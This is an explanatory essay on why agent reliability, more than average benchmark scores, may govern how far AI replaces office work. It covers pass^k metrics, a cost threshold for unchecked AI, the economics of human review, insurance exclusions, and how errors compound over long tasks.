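# Why reliability rather than average benchmark scores may determine whether AI can replace white-collar workers

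## What the reliability argument claims

The reliability argument is part of the debate over how many office workers artificial intelligence (AI) will replace. Its supporters hold that a firm can hand a job to an AI system only when it can depend on the system's work in each case, and that the benchmark scores most people use to follow AI progress do not measure this. A system may pass most of the tasks in a test and still be unfit to work alone, because the employer also needs to know which cases it will get wrong and how much damage the errors will do.

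### Agents, benchmarks and averages

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as files, browsers and databases. When a customer asks about a refund, an agent looks up the order, reads the shop's rules and pays the money back, whereas a plain chatbot only writes an answer. The model needs surrounding software to pass its commands to the tools and return the results. Testing an agent therefore means testing the model and that software together, according to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models.

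A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them. Anthropic calls each attempt at a task a trial and calls whatever marks it a grader. A careful grader checks the outcome rather than relying on the agent's report. If the agent reports that it has booked a flight, the grader checks whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. In the simplest scheme, each trial earns 1 for success or 0 for failure. The tester averages the marks for each task, then averages those results across all tasks and publishes the average score as a percentage.

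Averaging discards information about individual tasks. In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* how AI models did on tasks that staff at their research group, Epoch AI, regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. That figure alone doesn't show whether the models did about two thirds of the tasks well or about two thirds of every task, and an office manager would treat those cases very differently.

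How much the difference matters depends on whether the firm wants the agent for automation, where AI does a task without a person, or augmentation, where AI helps a person who stays responsible for it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains that a programmer who reads an assistant's suggestions before using them can catch its mistakes, which is why coding assistants could spread widely despite making many. With automation, nobody checks the work first. The paper gives the example of Air Canada, whose website chatbot told a bereaved customer that he could claim a discount after his trip, against the airline's policy. No employee saw the answer before he acted on it, and a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay.

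### One success or every success

Researchers who test agents use three measures. Pass@1 is the chance that an agent succeeds on a single attempt, averaged over the tasks, which is the same as its average score. Pass@k is the chance that it succeeds at least once in k attempts at the same task, and pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") is the chance that it succeeds in all k attempts.

The "at least once" measure comes from tests of code-writing models, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gave it its standard form. It suits programming because a developer can generate several programs, run each through automatic tests and keep one that works. A customer service agent can't retry in this way, so *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k along with a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer of a shop or an airline. The agent has a written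 policy and tools that alter a database of orders or bookings. A trial scores 1 only if the final database matches the correct one and the agent has told the customer everything the task requires. The simulated customer words the same request differently each time, so repeated trials show whether the agent can handle it consistently.

For a single task on which an agent succeeds with probability p, and whose attempts are independent of one another, the formulas are short:

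- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k = p^k

The tester calculates pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k trials of a task, for each task and then averages the results. Because the agent's true success rate on a task, p, is unknown, Yao and colleagues run the task n times, count the c successes, and calculate what share of all possible groups of k trials contains only successes. If an agent succeeds in six of eight trials, 15 of the 70 possible groups of four contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 21%. Raising the observed 75% success rate to the fourth power would give 32%, but that method overestimates pass^4 on average.

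Two hypothetical agents take a test with ten types of task in equal numbers. Agent A always succeeds on eight types and always fails on the other two. Agent B succeeds 80% of the time on every type.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success by task type | 100% on eight types, 0% on two | 80% on all ten |
| pass@1 (average score) | 80% | 80% |
| pass@4 | 80% | 99.8% |
| pass^4 | 80% | 41% |

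The two agents have the same leaderboard score, but A can be much more useful to a firm. If the firm can recognise the two types of work that A gets wrong when they arrive, it can send those to its staff and let A do the other eight unchecked. It has to check everything B does, since any piece of work may be the one in five that fails. Until somebody has noticed which types A gets wrong, though, A is no safer than B to leave unchecked. Repeated testing will reveal those types, but it can't do the same for B, because B's failures aren't confined to particular types of work.

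B is the better agent when checking takes little effort. With four attempts and a dependable way to pick out a correct one, B will almost always succeed, while A will fail on its two types however often it tries. This holds only if the attempts are independent, because four attempts that share one misunderstanding are little more likely to succeed than a single attempt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) identifies this assumption as critical to the measure.

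A and B are the two extremes. Any agent with an average of 80% must have a pass^4 between 41% and 80%, and the more its failures cluster on particular tasks, the higher its pass^4. With real agents, the degree of clustering varies from one test to another. The 2026 essay *AI's Reliability Gap*, which makes the full argument about white-collar jobs, lists scores for versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a model since superseded. On a banking version of τ-bench, the model had a pass@1 of about 37% and a pass^4 of about 21%. Its pass^4 would have been 2% if it had been equally likely to pass every task, like B, and 37% if it had always passed some tasks and always failed the rest, like A. The actual figure is about midway, so its successes clustered on some of the tasks, but it was far from fully consistent. On TaxBench, a test built from the work of a tax firm, the figures were about 78% on one attempt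 and 29% on all five. Since 29% is almost exactly 78% raised to the fifth power, either the agent was almost equally likely to pass every task, like B, or the figure was calculated from the average instead of counted from repeated runs.

### Four meanings of "reliable"

Writers on this subject use the word "reliable" for at least four properties.

The simplest meaning of reliability is a high enough success rate. An agent that files 99.9% of invoices correctly is reliable in this sense, regardless of what happens to the other 0.1%. Engineers count success rates in "nines", so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three.

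A second meaning of reliability is consistency, which means that the agent does the same thing when it meets the same case again, even if the wording is slightly different. Agent A is perfectly consistent, even on the work it cannot do. An inconsistent agent might approve a refund for one customer and refuse it to another in the same position, which exposes the firm to complaints and perhaps a lawsuit even if the agent's average score is respectable.

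Reliability also includes failing predictably. A good junior employee says when she is unsure. Agents can also rate their own confidence, and if the ratings separate good work from bad, a firm can accept the half rated most confident and send the rest to a person. Rabanser and colleagues point out that the percentages need not be accurate for this purpose, as long as they rank the cases correctly. If an agent reports 70% confidence in everything, the firm can't use the ratings to sort its work, even if the agent is right 70% of the time.

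The last property is limited harm. The same researchers imagine two file-management agents that both complete 80% of their tasks. One sometimes puts a document in the wrong folder, while the other has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. For some work, this property overrides all the others. *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (2026) presents an index that rates occupational tasks by what AI can do and by the consequences of failure. The index gives an automation score of zero to any task whose failure could cause severe physical harm, however capable the technology is.

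An average score measures the success rate, but not consistency or the predictability and severity of failures. It also doesn't show the success rate for each task a firm wants to automate, because it covers whatever mix of tasks the test's designers chose. The pass^k metric uses repeated runs to measure consistency, but it doesn't measure how predictable or severe the failures are.

Because "reliability" has different meanings, people sometimes argue about different things. Rabanser and colleagues, who split reliability into twelve metrics, deliberately exclude the success rate from all of them so that an agent cannot look more reliable just by becoming more capable. *AI's Reliability Gap* uses the term more broadly. Of the ten benchmarks it cites as evidence that agents are unreliable, only three come with a pass^k score, and most of the others show agents failing too often on a single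 attempt. Such failures are a good reason not to hire an agent, but they are already reflected in average scores and would become less frequent as those scores rose.

### The argument step by step

Different writers stress different parts of the case. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. To replace a worker outright, a firm must let an agent's work take effect without a person checking each piece.
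2. A firm will do this for a given task only if the agent succeeds often enough on that task, and if the remaining failures are foreseeable or mild enough for the firm to bear.
3. Where an agent falls short, a person has to review its work, and the review uses up much of the time that the agent would otherwise save.
4. Most office jobs combine many tasks, and a few that agents cannot be left alone with may keep a person in the post.
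5. An average score does not show whether an agent is good enough on any particular task.
6. On most office tasks present agents fall short, and their reliability is improving more slowly than their average scores.
7. Therefore reliability, and not the average score, determines which office jobs firms hand over to AI and when. Anyone who forecasts job losses from average scores alone will expect them too early.

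The example of Agents A and B is enough to show arithmetically that averages omit information a firm needs. The claim that reliability is improving slowly is empirical, and Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan call their findings tentative in *New Paper*, a summary of their study for general readers.

They also address the objection that the distinction between reliability and accuracy stops mattering once agents are accurate enough. An agent that is always right is automatically consistent and has no failures to predict or contain. They accept this for a perfect agent, but for high-stakes work without supervision, they think the distinction stops mattering only at three to five nines of accuracy (99.9% to 99.999%). They expect each further nine to be about as hard to reach as the one before. If further nines are easier to reach than they expect, rising average accuracy will make agents reliable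 enough without anyone working on reliability specifically.

The reliability argument depends on human review being expensive. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, a survey of the dispute for the Carnegie Endowment, observes that a firm may have to check all of a model's work even if the model is right 99% of the time, and that checking is often not much quicker than doing the work. But a need for review doesn't save every job. Tawil's own example of how technology can cut employment is the supermarket checkout, where four kiosks and one attendant replace four cashiers. The attendant is needed to watch the kiosks, but there are still three fewer jobs. Similarly, if one person can check the output of five AI agents in a day, even unreliable agents can displace workers.

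### Held back, or stored up

People who accept most of these premises still draw opposite conclusions about the labour market.

Some people expect the gap to hold back job losses. Tawil calls them "the patient" and lists the "reliability gap" as one of their three main reasons, along with limits on what AI can do and the slow pace of organisational change. They expect displacement to take at least several decades. *AI's Reliability Gap* similarly doubts that AI will displace most white-collar labour in the foreseeable future, and Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that unreliability may be one reason why the rapid effects some people predicted have not appeared. On this view, agents become reliable at one kind of task after another, and in the meantime many workers move from doing the work to checking it.

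The rival expectation is that the reliability gap delays job losses, which then come suddenly. A firm that needs 99% reliability has little reason to dismiss anyone when agents reach 90% or 95%, so payrolls barely change while the technology improves. Once agents pass 99%, the reason to keep paying a person disappears. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) derives this pattern from a model in which a firm assigns each task to a worker or a machine, whichever costs less after adjusting for risk. It predicts periods of almost no adoption followed by rapid spread and spikes in layoffs. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) attributes the sudden losses to competition. Firms may first reduce their human staff gradually, until companies run entirely by machines become cheaper and drive the human-run ones out of business.

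In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner gave another reason to expect a jolt, in the *From GPT-4 to AGI* section of Situational Awareness. He argued that companies need to do a lot of tedious work to integrate half-capable agents, but very little to integrate one that can join like a new remote employee. Companies might still be struggling to install the weaker agents when the better ones arrived, and much of the economic value would then come at once.

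The two camps disagree largely about how much firms' reliability requirements vary. If the requirements differ greatly between tasks and employers, agents will meet them one at a time over many years. If they are similar, a single generation of models could meet many of them at once. Steady employment figures are consistent with both views while agents remain below the requirements, so employment in that period is a poor guide to what will happen once agents meet them.

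## When an error-prone system is cheaper than a worker

The reliability an agent needs before a firm lets it work unchecked depends on what the firm pays a person for the work and what a mistake would cost. The firm can use simple arithmetic to turn those amounts into a required success rate for any one task, and to work out when an agent below that rate can still save labour.

### The threshold for unchecked work

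Suppose a worker costs w per task and gets the task wrong at a rate e. An AI agent costs c per task and succeeds at a rate p. When a wrong result goes uncaught, the firm loses L, whoever made the mistake. L is the failure cost, and it covers everything from refunds and repairs to lost customers and legal claims. The expected cost of a task is the price of doing it plus the expected loss from errors:

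- worker: w + eL
- unchecked AI: c + (1 − p)L

Unchecked AI is cheaper when c + (1 − p)L is less than w + eL. Dividing both sides by L and rearranging gives the condition

p > 1 − e − (w − c)/L

The right-hand side is the reliability threshold. It equals the worker's own success rate, 1 − e, minus (w − c)/L, which is the rate of extra errors at which the added losses would cancel out the money the firm saves on each task.

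If a task costs $50 with a worker who errs 2% of the time and $2 with an agent, the agent saves $48 per task. When an uncaught error costs $100, the savings on a hundred tasks cover 48 extra errors, so the agent breaks even at 50% accuracy (98% minus 48 percentage points). When an error costs $1,000, the savings cover about five extra errors, and the break-even accuracy rises to about 93%. At $10,000 per error, they cover about half an error, and the break-even accuracy is 97.5%.

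An agent with a 95% success rate would therefore be good enough for the first two kinds of work but not the third, even though the worker, the wage and the agent are the same in all three. No single reliability threshold applies to all office work, so forecasters who wait for agents to reach 99% on everything will miss the tasks where 60% is enough.

The same pattern appears in simulations that involve no wages. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) studies how accurately AI agents must judge their teammates for acting on those judgments to help. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which the team loses lives for mistakes, the break-even accuracy was 62% when the team had five lives and 85% when it had one. In a second simulation, a coordinator assigned jobs to workers. For the kinds of error that could never cause the harmful outcome, the break-even accuracy stayed at 26% however severe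 that outcome was. So L depends on which mistakes an agent tends to make as well as on the task, and two agents with the same success rate can have different thresholds.

The threshold never rises above the worker's success rate, however large L becomes, because the agent costs less. With the figures above, it approaches 98%. By this calculation, a firm would demand three to five nines, the level that Rabanser and colleagues have in mind for high-stakes work, only if its staff were already that accurate or if an AI error cost it more than a human one.

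The formula leaves out several things that would make a real firm more cautious. It treats each task separately, although poor work on one task can spoil others. It counts only the average loss, so a hundred errors spread over a year weigh the same as a hundred in one morning, which can happen when every copy of an agent shares the same fault. It also requires a value of p for the firm's own work, which is hard to measure precisely. If an agent passes 195 of 200 trial tasks, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 94% to 99%, so the firm can't tell whether the agent clears a threshold of 97.5%.

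### Adding a reviewer

Firms can also let the agent do the task and pay a person to check it. Suppose the agent succeeds only 80% of the time and an uncaught error costs $1,000. Checking costs $15 a task and catches 90% of the agent's errors, and the worker redoes those tasks.

Out of a hundred tasks, the agent gets 20 wrong. The reviewer catches 18 of them, and redoing those costs $900. The other two slip through and cost $2,000. With $200 for the agent and $1,500 for checking, the total is $4,600, or $46 a task. The worker alone would cost $70 a task, made up of $50 in pay and $20 in expected losses, and the unchecked agent would cost $202. (These figures ignore errors in the redone work, which would add less than $4 a task.)

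An agent far below the 93% threshold has therefore cut the firm's costs by a third. Spending on human labor has fallen from $50 to $24 per task, with $15 for checking and $9 for redoing. Unless the firm takes on more work, it needs less than half as many human hours as before. As with Tawil's supermarket kiosks, the work takes fewer people, though somebody still has to watch the machine.

With review available, the firm has three options, and the cheapest one depends on the agent's success rate. The table gives the success rates at which one option becomes cheaper than another, using the same wage, error rate and checking costs.

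| Cost of an uncaught error | Reviewed AI beats the worker above | Unchecked AI beats the worker above | Unchecked AI beats reviewed AI above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 36% | 50% | 67% |
| $1,000 | 63% | 93% | 98.2% |
| $10,000 | 78% | 97.5% | 99.8% |

When an error costs $1,000, the firm should use the worker until the agent reaches 63% accuracy, then use the agent with a reviewer, and drop the reviewer only when the agent passes 98.2%. Between 93% and 98.2%, unchecked AI would be cheaper than the worker, but reviewed AI is cheaper still, because a $15 check that catches most errors is worth paying for until errors become very rare. This is one reason a firm might sensibly require more accuracy than its own staff achieve before dropping the reviewer.

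The cost of human work drops from $50 to about $31 a task when the firm first brings in the agent, declines slowly to about $16 as the agent improves and leaves less to redo, and then goes to zero when the firm stops checking. The first of the two sudden drops comes long before the agent is fit to work alone.

*Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) gives a similar result in a numerical example from statistics. It compares the cost of gathering enough evidence to decide between two hypotheses using cheap scores from AI, more expensive ones from people, or a mixture in which people verify some of the AI's scores. AI alone cost more than people alone at each of three error targets. But the mixture cost 35% less than people alone when the permitted error rate was 5%, and 39% less when it was 0.01%, although the stricter standard raised the total cost. These costs are calculated, not observed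 in a working firm, but they show that AI can be too error-prone to replace people and still reduce how much of their work a buyer needs.

### When review fails or runs short

The worked example assumes that the reviewer catches 90% of errors, and its result depends heavily on that figure. If the other figures stay the same, reviewed AI is cheaper than the worker only when the reviewer catches at least 77% of errors. Whether reviewers catch that many depends partly on their incentives.

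Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who decides for herself whether to hand a task to AI and how hard to check the result. She weighs her own gain from success and loss from failure against her own effort. More checking finds more errors, but with diminishing returns. If she hands the task over, the chance of a correct result is

p + (1 − p) × (chance that she detects an error) × (chance that she then gets it right)

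The employer lives with the outcome but does not control her choice.

For any given amount of checking, the worker's net gain from using AI is proportional to the share of work she hands over, so if handing over some of it benefits her, handing over all of it benefits her more. She therefore does the task by hand, hands it all over and checks it, or hands it all over without checking. A small change in her skill or in the AI's quality can switch her from one to another. These switches are abrupt partly because the gain is assumed to be proportional. When Huang and colleagues add a term that reduces her gain at an increasing rate as she delegates more, some workers hand over only part of the work and the change becomes smoother.

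In the model, a firm can also lose from its workers' use of AI even when using it is in the workers' own interest. A worker bears all the effort of checking but only part of the loss from an error. She is in effect applying the threshold formula with a smaller L than her employer's, so she may stop checking well before her employer would want. A better AI system can make this worse, because people who check poorly may hand over work they used to do themselves.

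To show how a firm might estimate these quantities, Huang and colleagues apply the model to one clinician from an experiment on reading chest X-rays. They count a case as correct only if all 14 possible findings match the experts' verdict. Of 38 cases, the clinician alone got 17 right, the AI alone got 14 right, and the clinician with the AI's output got 15 right in about a third less time than when working alone. Under the model, these results imply that the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. In the example above, a reviewer who caught the same share of errors would reduce the cost of the 80% agent only from $202 to about $199.

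One clinician and a difference of one or two cases can't establish how well people review AI, and Huang and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration, not a test. They also dropped the few cases in which the AI was right and the clinician wrong, because the model doesn't account for reviewers who turn correct work into incorrect work. Real reviewers sometimes do this, which adds a cost that isn't included in the $15 check. The model also assumes that people don't get better or worse at checking over time.

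The price of review may not stay at $15 either. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, model reviewers as a fixed-size team with a queue of cases. Every case the firm sends them delays the ones behind it, so the true cost of a check rises with the backlog. In their model, each case arrives with a risk score for the AI's answer, and the firm either accepts the answer or sends it to a person. As the queue grows, the cheapest policy accepts riskier answers without a check. When the AI becomes less accurate, for instance because the cases have changed, the cheapest policy sends more cases to people.

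These two rules conflict when the AI deteriorates at a busy time. Wang and Rachev prove that once workload and deterioration together pass a certain limit, no policy can both meet the safety standard and keep the queue from growing indefinitely. A firm that has halved its staff because of the $46 calculation could reach this point after one bad software update. The result assumes that the risk scores rank cases correctly and that the firm notices the deterioration at once. If either assumption is false, the firm needs a larger reserve of reviewers than the model implies.

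*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) extends the idea of scarce review to the whole economy, giving every task a cost to automate and a cost to verify. The cost to automate falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify equals the reviewer's wage, multiplied by the time it takes for an error to become apparent, divided by the reviewer's experience. A programmer learns within milliseconds that code won't compile, while an investor may wait years to learn that a start-up was a bad bet. This could explain why the first widely used AI products wrote short answers and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds.

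In their terms, a task is safe to automate if AI does it for less than a worker's wage and a person can verify the result within the firm's budget for checking. They worry about tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. They expect firms to automate many of these anyway, because part of the harm falls on other people. They also expect experienced reviewers to become scarcer, because people learn to judge work by first doing it, and AI is taking over the junior jobs where they learned. They consider a second AI system a poor substitute for a human reviewer, because both systems may miss the same errors.

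Catalini and colleagues assume the shapes of these cost curves rather than estimating them, so the model cannot show how much office work falls into the dangerous group. A more basic limitation is that the model treats unverified AI work as adding nothing to useful output, however often it is right. This rules out the case that the threshold formula describes, in which an agent becomes accurate enough for a firm to stop checking its work. The model is therefore better evidence that review can become a bottleneck than that every agent will need review.

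### Paying for more accuracy

A firm can also spend money to raise the agent's success rate. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) examine how far it should go. They trained image-recognition models in 80 configurations, varying the amount of data, model size and number of categories, and measured how quickly errors fell. Each further improvement took more data and computing than the one before, so a firm will often reach a point where the next improvement costs more than the labour it saves. If the firm stops there, AI does part of the task and a person finishes it, as when software narrows hundreds of possible animal species down to a few and a zoologist chooses among them.

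Li and colleagues needed to know how accurately AI must do each task before it could take over completely. In 2023, they surveyed 3,778 American adults, each of whom chose an occupation they knew. For each visual task, respondents gave the typical error rate of employees who do it now. The researchers averaged about ten answers per task and used the average to set the required accuracy. Respondents also gave the worst error rate an employer would accept, but the calculation uses the typical rate.

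Li and colleagues set the bar at 1 − e, in the notation of the threshold formula, which is the level the formula approaches when errors are extremely expensive. That bar is much too high when a mistake costs $100, as in the worked example, where a firm would accept 50% rather than 98%. The figures are also estimates by people who know the work rather than counts of actual mistakes.

Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest long-run arrangement, not just a stage on the way to full automation. Their results support this only for firms that build their own systems. For those firms, automation is cost-effective for 10.8% of the wages paid for visual tasks, with 8.4 points from partial automation and 2.4 from full automation. If one supplier could sell the same system to every firm in the economy and spread the development cost, automation would be cost-effective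 for 99.6% of those wages, with 95.8 points from full automation. Office automation seems to be developing more like the second case, since firms mostly rent general-purpose AI agents from a few large suppliers.

The study covers only image recognition, which even with a shared supplier could automate work accounting for less than 4% of all American pay. Li and colleagues suggest that the same logic applies to language models but do not test it. They count only the labour that AI saves, with no separate charge for errors, so the study is more informative about the cost of accuracy than the cost of mistakes. They also assume that the person's remaining work shrinks in proportion to the uncertainty the AI removes, but a lawyer who must reread a whole contract to find one wrong clause saves much less than that.

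### People make mistakes too

Whether an AI agent is cheaper than a worker depends on the worker's error rate as much as the agent's. Each additional percentage point of human error lowers the reliability the agent needs by one point. An employer that demands perfection from an agent but tolerates mistakes from staff is paying for more accuracy than its staff provided.

Human error rates in clerical work vary widely. *Text data extraction for a prospective, research-focused data mart* reports six errors in 1,100 items (0.5%) that people had copied from hospital records using double entry, in which two entries of the same data have to agree. It also cites an error rate of 10% for a method in which staff write the data on paper first. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant* cites an estimate of about 30% for one person extracting data from research articles, counting even small discrepancies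 as errors. If an error costs $1,000 and the other figures stay the same, the threshold for unchecked AI is about 95% against the most accurate of these workers and 65% against the least accurate.

The rate also depends on what counts as one task. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* reports errors at four research sites where staff typed the same data twice so that supervisors could find the differences. Between 0.02% and 2.12% of entries were wrong. But each participant's record contained hundreds of entries, and between 8% and 44% of records had at least one error. If a benchmark counted every record with a wrong entry as a failure, staff at the worst site would have scored 56%. Errors at that site were clustered, with about 33 in each faulty record. If they had been spread at random, almost every record would have contained one.

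These studies all concern copying and extracting data for medical research, so they are little guide to how often accountants or lawyers make serious mistakes. An agent's errors may also differ in kind from theirs. Still, the studies show that "as good as a person" can mean very different things, and that a firm should measure its staff and its agents in the same units before comparing them.

### Who pays for the mistake

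A firm may have reason to fear an agent's errors more than a worker's, even if both make the same number. Managers have long experience with the mistakes people make. They can retrain or dismiss an employee who keeps making them, a licensed professional may carry personal responsibility, and the firm's insurance may cover ordinary negligence. A comparison with human error therefore has to account for the difference in L.

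Giving each its own failure cost changes the threshold to

p > 1 − (w − c + e × L for the worker)/(L for the AI)

Suppose that an error costs $10,000 and the firm's insurer pays $8,000 of that if a person made it, but nothing if an agent did. Leaving premiums aside, the agent's break-even success rate rises from 97.5% to 99.1%. Liability can therefore lead a firm to require an agent to be more reliable than the worker, who succeeds 98% of the time.

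Insurers appear to be drawing this distinction. In August, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that they seemed to be preparing to exclude AI risks. In November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described exclusions spreading through general liability policies and errors-and-omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes. The same month, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reported Erin Kenneally's view that insurers are writing AI out of policies faster than they are writing it in. Kenneally has a commercial interest in the problem, because her company wants to supply insurers with the evidence to price AI risks. These reports suggest that exclusions are increasing, but they don't give the share of firms that have lost cover.

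Some researchers treat liability as a firm limit on automation. *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* caps a task's automation score at 0.3 if a failure could lead to serious litigation, however capable the AI. The researchers chose that ceiling themselves. They also asked 31 experts to rate the risk of 100 work activities. On activities where the AI models doing the scoring disagreed, the models' average risk rating was 2.5 out of 5, compared with 2.9 from experts in management, law and similar fields. People who answer for failures may well see more risk in them, but a modest difference in ratings doesn't justify a fixed ceiling. In the threshold formula, a larger L raises the required success rate but never makes it unattainable.

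The law determines how much of the damage counts towards L. If the tribunal had not made Air Canada pay for its chatbot's advice, the customer would have borne the loss, and the airline would have been better off, by its own calculation, leaving the chatbot unchecked. Stricter liability makes firms bear more of the harm. Catalini and colleagues expect it to lead firms to spend more on verification, which would keep more people in reviewing jobs.

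Insurance could also lower the success rate that firms require of agents. According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), a San Francisco startup called Harbor has raised $10 million to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad decisions before they take effect and cover the remaining risk with its own money. If such cover became cheap and common, the required rate would fall for many firms at about the same time, and they could stop checking agents that had not improved.

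## How errors add up over long tasks

The threshold formula uses an agent's success rate on a whole task. Most office tasks take many steps, so an agent that rarely gets any one step wrong can still fail most tasks.

### Success to the power n

Suppose that a task has n steps, that the agent gets each step right with probability p, and that one wrong step ruins the result. If errors at different steps are independent, the agent completes the task with probability

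p^n

An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. To succeed 90% of the time, it has to get about 99.9% of steps right. In the earlier example where an uncaught error costs $10,000, unchecked AI became cheaper than the worker at a success rate of 97.5%. Reaching that rate on a 100-step task allows about one mistake in every 4,000 steps.

### A half-life for agents

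Steps are hard to count in real work, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured task length in time instead. His data came from METR, a research organisation that ran AI agents on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. METR summarises each agent's performance by its 50% time horizon, the length of task the agent has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a human.

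Ord supposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, where a task's length is the time a person would need for it. The chance of success would then decline exponentially with task length, like radioactive decay, and the 50% horizon would be the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work would have a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

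The horizon for any other success rate q follows from the 50% horizon:

horizon at q = 50% horizon × ln(q)/ln(0.5)

The 80% horizon, the length of task an AI completes 80% of the time, is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by ten.

This curve fitted the data about as well as METR's own, which has an extra parameter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon was therefore about a quarter of its 50% horizon, while the half-life model predicts about a third, but the difference is within the margin of error. METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports that models' 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, so the half-life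 model seems to overestimate how often agents succeed at short tasks.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard because a reanalysis of METR's data had persuaded him that the hazard falls as a task proceeds. Agents would then do better than the half-life model predicts on very long tasks and worse on short ones. With the typical fitted value, the 99% horizon is less than a thousandth of the 50% horizon. An agent that completes ten-hour tasks half the time would reach 99% on tasks of about nine minutes under the half-life model, but only on tasks of about half a minute under the declining-hazard model. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the declining-hazard model and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Ord concludes that horizons at this level are deeply uncertain, which is a problem for employers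 who need 99% reliability.

The hazard may also only seem to fall because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose that half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and the other half are easy, with a half-life of 100 hours. Agents would complete 52% of four-hour tasks and 47% of eight-hour tasks. The hazard seems almost to vanish after four hours, but only because agents already fail nearly all the hard four-hour tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a curve like METR's can't distinguish this mixture from a hazard that really falls during each task.

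Repeated runs can help show whether an agent's hazard, its risk of failing at each point in a task, changes as the task goes on. If the hazard is constant, the agent should succeed twice in a row on tasks of a given length as often as it succeeds once on tasks twice as long. If the hazard falls, the longer tasks that match this success rate should be more than twice as long, and if it rises, less than twice. For the strongest models in METR's data, Zhao found that they were typically only 1.3 to 1.4 times as long, which points to a rising hazard. This evidence is fragile, because it disappears in METR's newer data when the analysis includes only tasks on which people were actually timed. Even a real rise might mean only that tasks get harder for AI faster than they get longer for people. But Zhao found no sign of a falling hazard in any model.

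Researchers can avoid some of these problems by lengthening the same kind of task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) did this for 36 combinations of model and task, using 10,664 runs. In 28 of them, the best fit was a curve in which each added step cuts the success rate by the same proportion, as in the p^n formula. In the other eight, the success rate stayed high up to a certain length and then dropped sharply. Ordinary office work may behave differently. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covered thousands of tasks from the labour market and found that success fell much more gradually as tasks got longer.

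### Small gains, much longer tasks

The same formula also supports a more optimistic conclusion. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve it for the number of steps, H, that a model can complete at a chosen success rate s:

H = ln(s)/ln(p)

| Success per step | Success on 100 steps | Steps completed at 50% success | Steps completed at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
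| 99% | 37% | about 70 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 90% | about 700 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 99% | about 7,000 | 100 |

Improving reliability per step from 99% to 99.9% makes the feasible task ten times longer, though it adds only 0.9 percentage points to the score on a test of single steps. If each additional nine is about as hard to reach as the one before, as Rabanser and colleagues expect, equal amounts of progress will each multiply the length by ten. The last column is less encouraging for employers, because a model that can complete 7,000 steps half the time can complete only 100 if it has to succeed 99% of the time.

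Sinha and colleagues then tested whether accuracy per step stays constant. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Most models were almost perfect on the first word, but within 15 words even the best model in the first group tested got the total wrong more than half the time.

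Part of the reason was that mistakes led to more mistakes. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier answers, accuracy at the hundredth word fell, and it fell further the more errors they planted. Larger models had the same weakness, but models trained to write out their reasoning before answering did not. These reasoning models also managed far more steps at once. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced both.

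Adding numbers from a list is much simpler than office work, and Sinha and colleagues say that success at it is necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks. Their results do show that models can fail long tasks by making mistakes while carrying out a plan they already have. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this view with evidence that the loss of accuracy on long mechanical tasks matched an accumulation of small random errors, not a collapse of reasoning.

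### Checking, retrying and voting

The p^n formula assumes that errors can't be undone, but people often undo them, for instance when a column of figures doesn't match its total. If a check catches and repairs a share d of mistakes before later steps build on them, the error rate per step falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − d). For an agent with 99% accuracy per step, a check that catches and repairs 90% of mistakes raises effective accuracy to 99.9% and the chance of completing a 100-step task from 37% to 90%.

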